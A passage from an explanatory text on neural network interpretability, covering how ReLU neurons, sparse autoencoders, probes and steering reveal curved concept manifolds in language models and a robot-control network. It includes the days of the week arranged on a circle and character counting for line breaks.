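Along the circle, the output peaks at 0°, like that of a distance neuron centred at (1, 0). The two kinds of neuron are equivalent for inputs of equal length, and the activation vectors on the circle all have the same length. The output no longer peaks at (1, 0) if inputs can leave the circle. At (5, 0), the pre-activation is 4.2, 21 times its value at (1, 0).

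Ten such neurons, with weights pointing 36° apart, would cover the circle with overlapping patches. About two would be active at any angle, and their relative activations would show where the input lay between their centres. *Neuroscience-inspired online unsupervised learning algorithms* (2019) derives this arrangement as the optimal solution to a clustering problem in which an input can belong partly to several clusters. For data on a circle, in the limit of many neurons, each neuron's response is a cosine cut off at zero.

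A single ReLU neuron can respond to the middle of a range and ignore both ends only if the range lies along a curve in activation space. Along a straight line, the neuron's pre-activation only rises, only falls or stays constant. If a stretch of the curve sticks out far enough, a hyperplane can cut it off from the rest, so the neuron can respond to that stretch alone.

Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If the days are evenly spaced, a hyperplane can separate any one of them from the other six. For example, a neuron with weights (1, 0) has a dot product of 1 with the day at 0° and 0.62 with its neighbours, so any threshold between those values isolates that day. Hindupur and colleagues cite the circle as evidence that hyperplanes cannot separate some concepts, but it shows instead that one direction is not enough to represent the whole week.

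### Curved concepts in language models

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for such curves in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. A manifold is a curve, a surface or a similar shape in more dimensions. The researchers gave the model sentences that differed mainly in one quantity, such as "They are 40 years old", and recorded activations from one of its middle layers. The activations for days formed a circle, those for years a helix, and those for colours a bowl-shaped surface. The researchers then trained five kinds of SAE on the model's activations for ordinary text, and distinguished several ways an SAE could represent a manifold.

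In capture, a small fixed group of features reconstructs the whole shape. For example, two features can reproduce every point on a circle if their activations are 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ and the decoder subtracts 1 from each coordinate. Both features are active almost everywhere, and neither corresponds to a particular part of the circle.

In tiling, each feature covers one part of the manifold, as the ten neurons above do. Bhalla and colleagues call a less orderly version "dilution", in which many redundant features overlap and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

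The first test of these ideas used artificial data, in which each input was the sum of points on 4 of 48 known manifolds. TopK SAEs came closest to capture when they kept about four features per input. When they kept more, they moved towards dilution.

The SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B were also diluted. Adding features kept improving reconstructions well beyond the number of dimensions each manifold occupied. A feature's activation, plotted against the quantity it represented, often formed a smooth bump. Neuroscientists call such a plot a tuning curve. Some features for years peaked every ten years and so represented the last digit, while others carried information about the decade. A half-space feature could produce the repeated peaks if the helix made one turn per decade, because its weights could respond to position around the turn and ignore position along the axis.

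A linear neuron can produce a tuning curve with a single bump, so such a curve is not evidence that a feature stores a prototype. The bump also does not define a complete concept, since the feature may respond to one stretch of a continuous quantity only because the SAE happened to divide it there. When Bhalla and colleagues compared different SAEs, the individual features matched poorly, but each manifold that the features jointly encoded had a similar arrangement across SAEs.

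Grouping the features that cover the same manifold is difficult. Comparing their decoder directions did not identify the groups, because features that cover different parts of a manifold can point in very different directions. Methods based on which features were active together worked better, including a model from physics that estimates the direct link between each pair of features. Features that are never active together can still belong to one group if each covers a different part of the manifold.

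*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku uses both local detectors and a flat boundary to decide where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives text as tokens, which don't show how long a line is, so it has to count characters. It represents the count on a curved manifold, which families of SAE features divide into ranges. Gurnee and colleagues compared these features to place cells, biological neurons that each fire when an animal is in a particular location.

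The model then combines the count with the line's width to estimate how much room is left. It represents this estimate and its estimate of the next word's length at right angles to each other, so that a hyperplane can separate the cases where it should break the line from those where it should not. In a simplified example, the model should break the line if there are 5 characters of room and the next word has 7 letters, but not if there are 7 characters of room and the word has 5 letters. If both numbers were added to the same coordinate, each case would give 12. With separate coordinates, a linear neuron can subtract the room from the word's length and fire when the result is positive.

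Gurnee and colleagues checked their account by intervening on the model's activations. They also found character sequences that disrupted the counting, and they compared these sequences to visual illusions.

### The case for directions

Directions have a practical advantage when several concepts occur together, because their contributions can be added. Suppose an activation vector is the sum of one of 7 vectors for the day of the week and one of 5 for the tone of the text. A decoder with 12 directions can produce all 35 combinations. With prototypes that lie close to the data, each combination needs its own prototype. A third concept with 10 values would raise the totals to 22 directions or 350 prototypes.

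Bhalla and colleagues proved that if the days and tones occupy perpendicular parts of activation space, and every tone's vector has length at least δ, then any prototype within ε of a real combination is at least δ − ε from every pure day vector. The prototypes therefore describe combinations and do not separate the concepts that produced them. This limitation matters for SpaDE, whose published tests used only mutually exclusive concepts. On Llama-3.1-8B, SpaDE explained about 62% of the variation in activations, compared with 84% to 96% for the direction-based SAEs.

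*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) used linear probes to study MolmoBot, a network that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. One probe recovered the gripper's three-dimensional position with an R² of 0.92, meaning it explained 92% of the variation in position. Straight movements of the gripper also produced nearly straight paths in the part of activation space that the probe used, so a larger coordinate there means the gripper is farther along in that direction. Another probe detected whether the gripper was touching its target with 91.3% accuracy.

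A successful probe does not show what shape a concept has. A probe that reads off the first coordinate of a circle recovers cos θ perfectly, but it returns the same value for 30° and −30°. In MolmoBot, distance to the target is a single number, yet the network represents it along two almost perpendicular directions, one for distances under 15 centimetres and one for longer distances. A single probe for all distances would have missed this division. Erasing 32 directions that carried long distances reduced the R² for those distances from 0.84 to nearly zero, while short distances remained readable with an R² of 0.71.

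Steering, which changes a network's behaviour by altering its activations, gives stronger evidence than a probe because it shows that the network uses the information. In MolmoBot, changing the activations that represent an open or closed gripper reversed the command to the arm. A fixed direction suits a two-state concept like this one.

On a curved manifold, moving in a fixed direction soon leads away from the activations that the network normally produces. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line between neighbouring days is 0.90 from the centre, close to the circle. The midpoint between days three apart is only 0.22 from the centre, where no day lies.

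Bhalla and colleagues avoided most of this problem by moving in short straight steps between the average activations for successive values of a quantity. The model's predictions then changed smoothly, for example from Wednesday to Thursday. The averages served as prototypes, and the difference between each successive pair gave the direction of a step.
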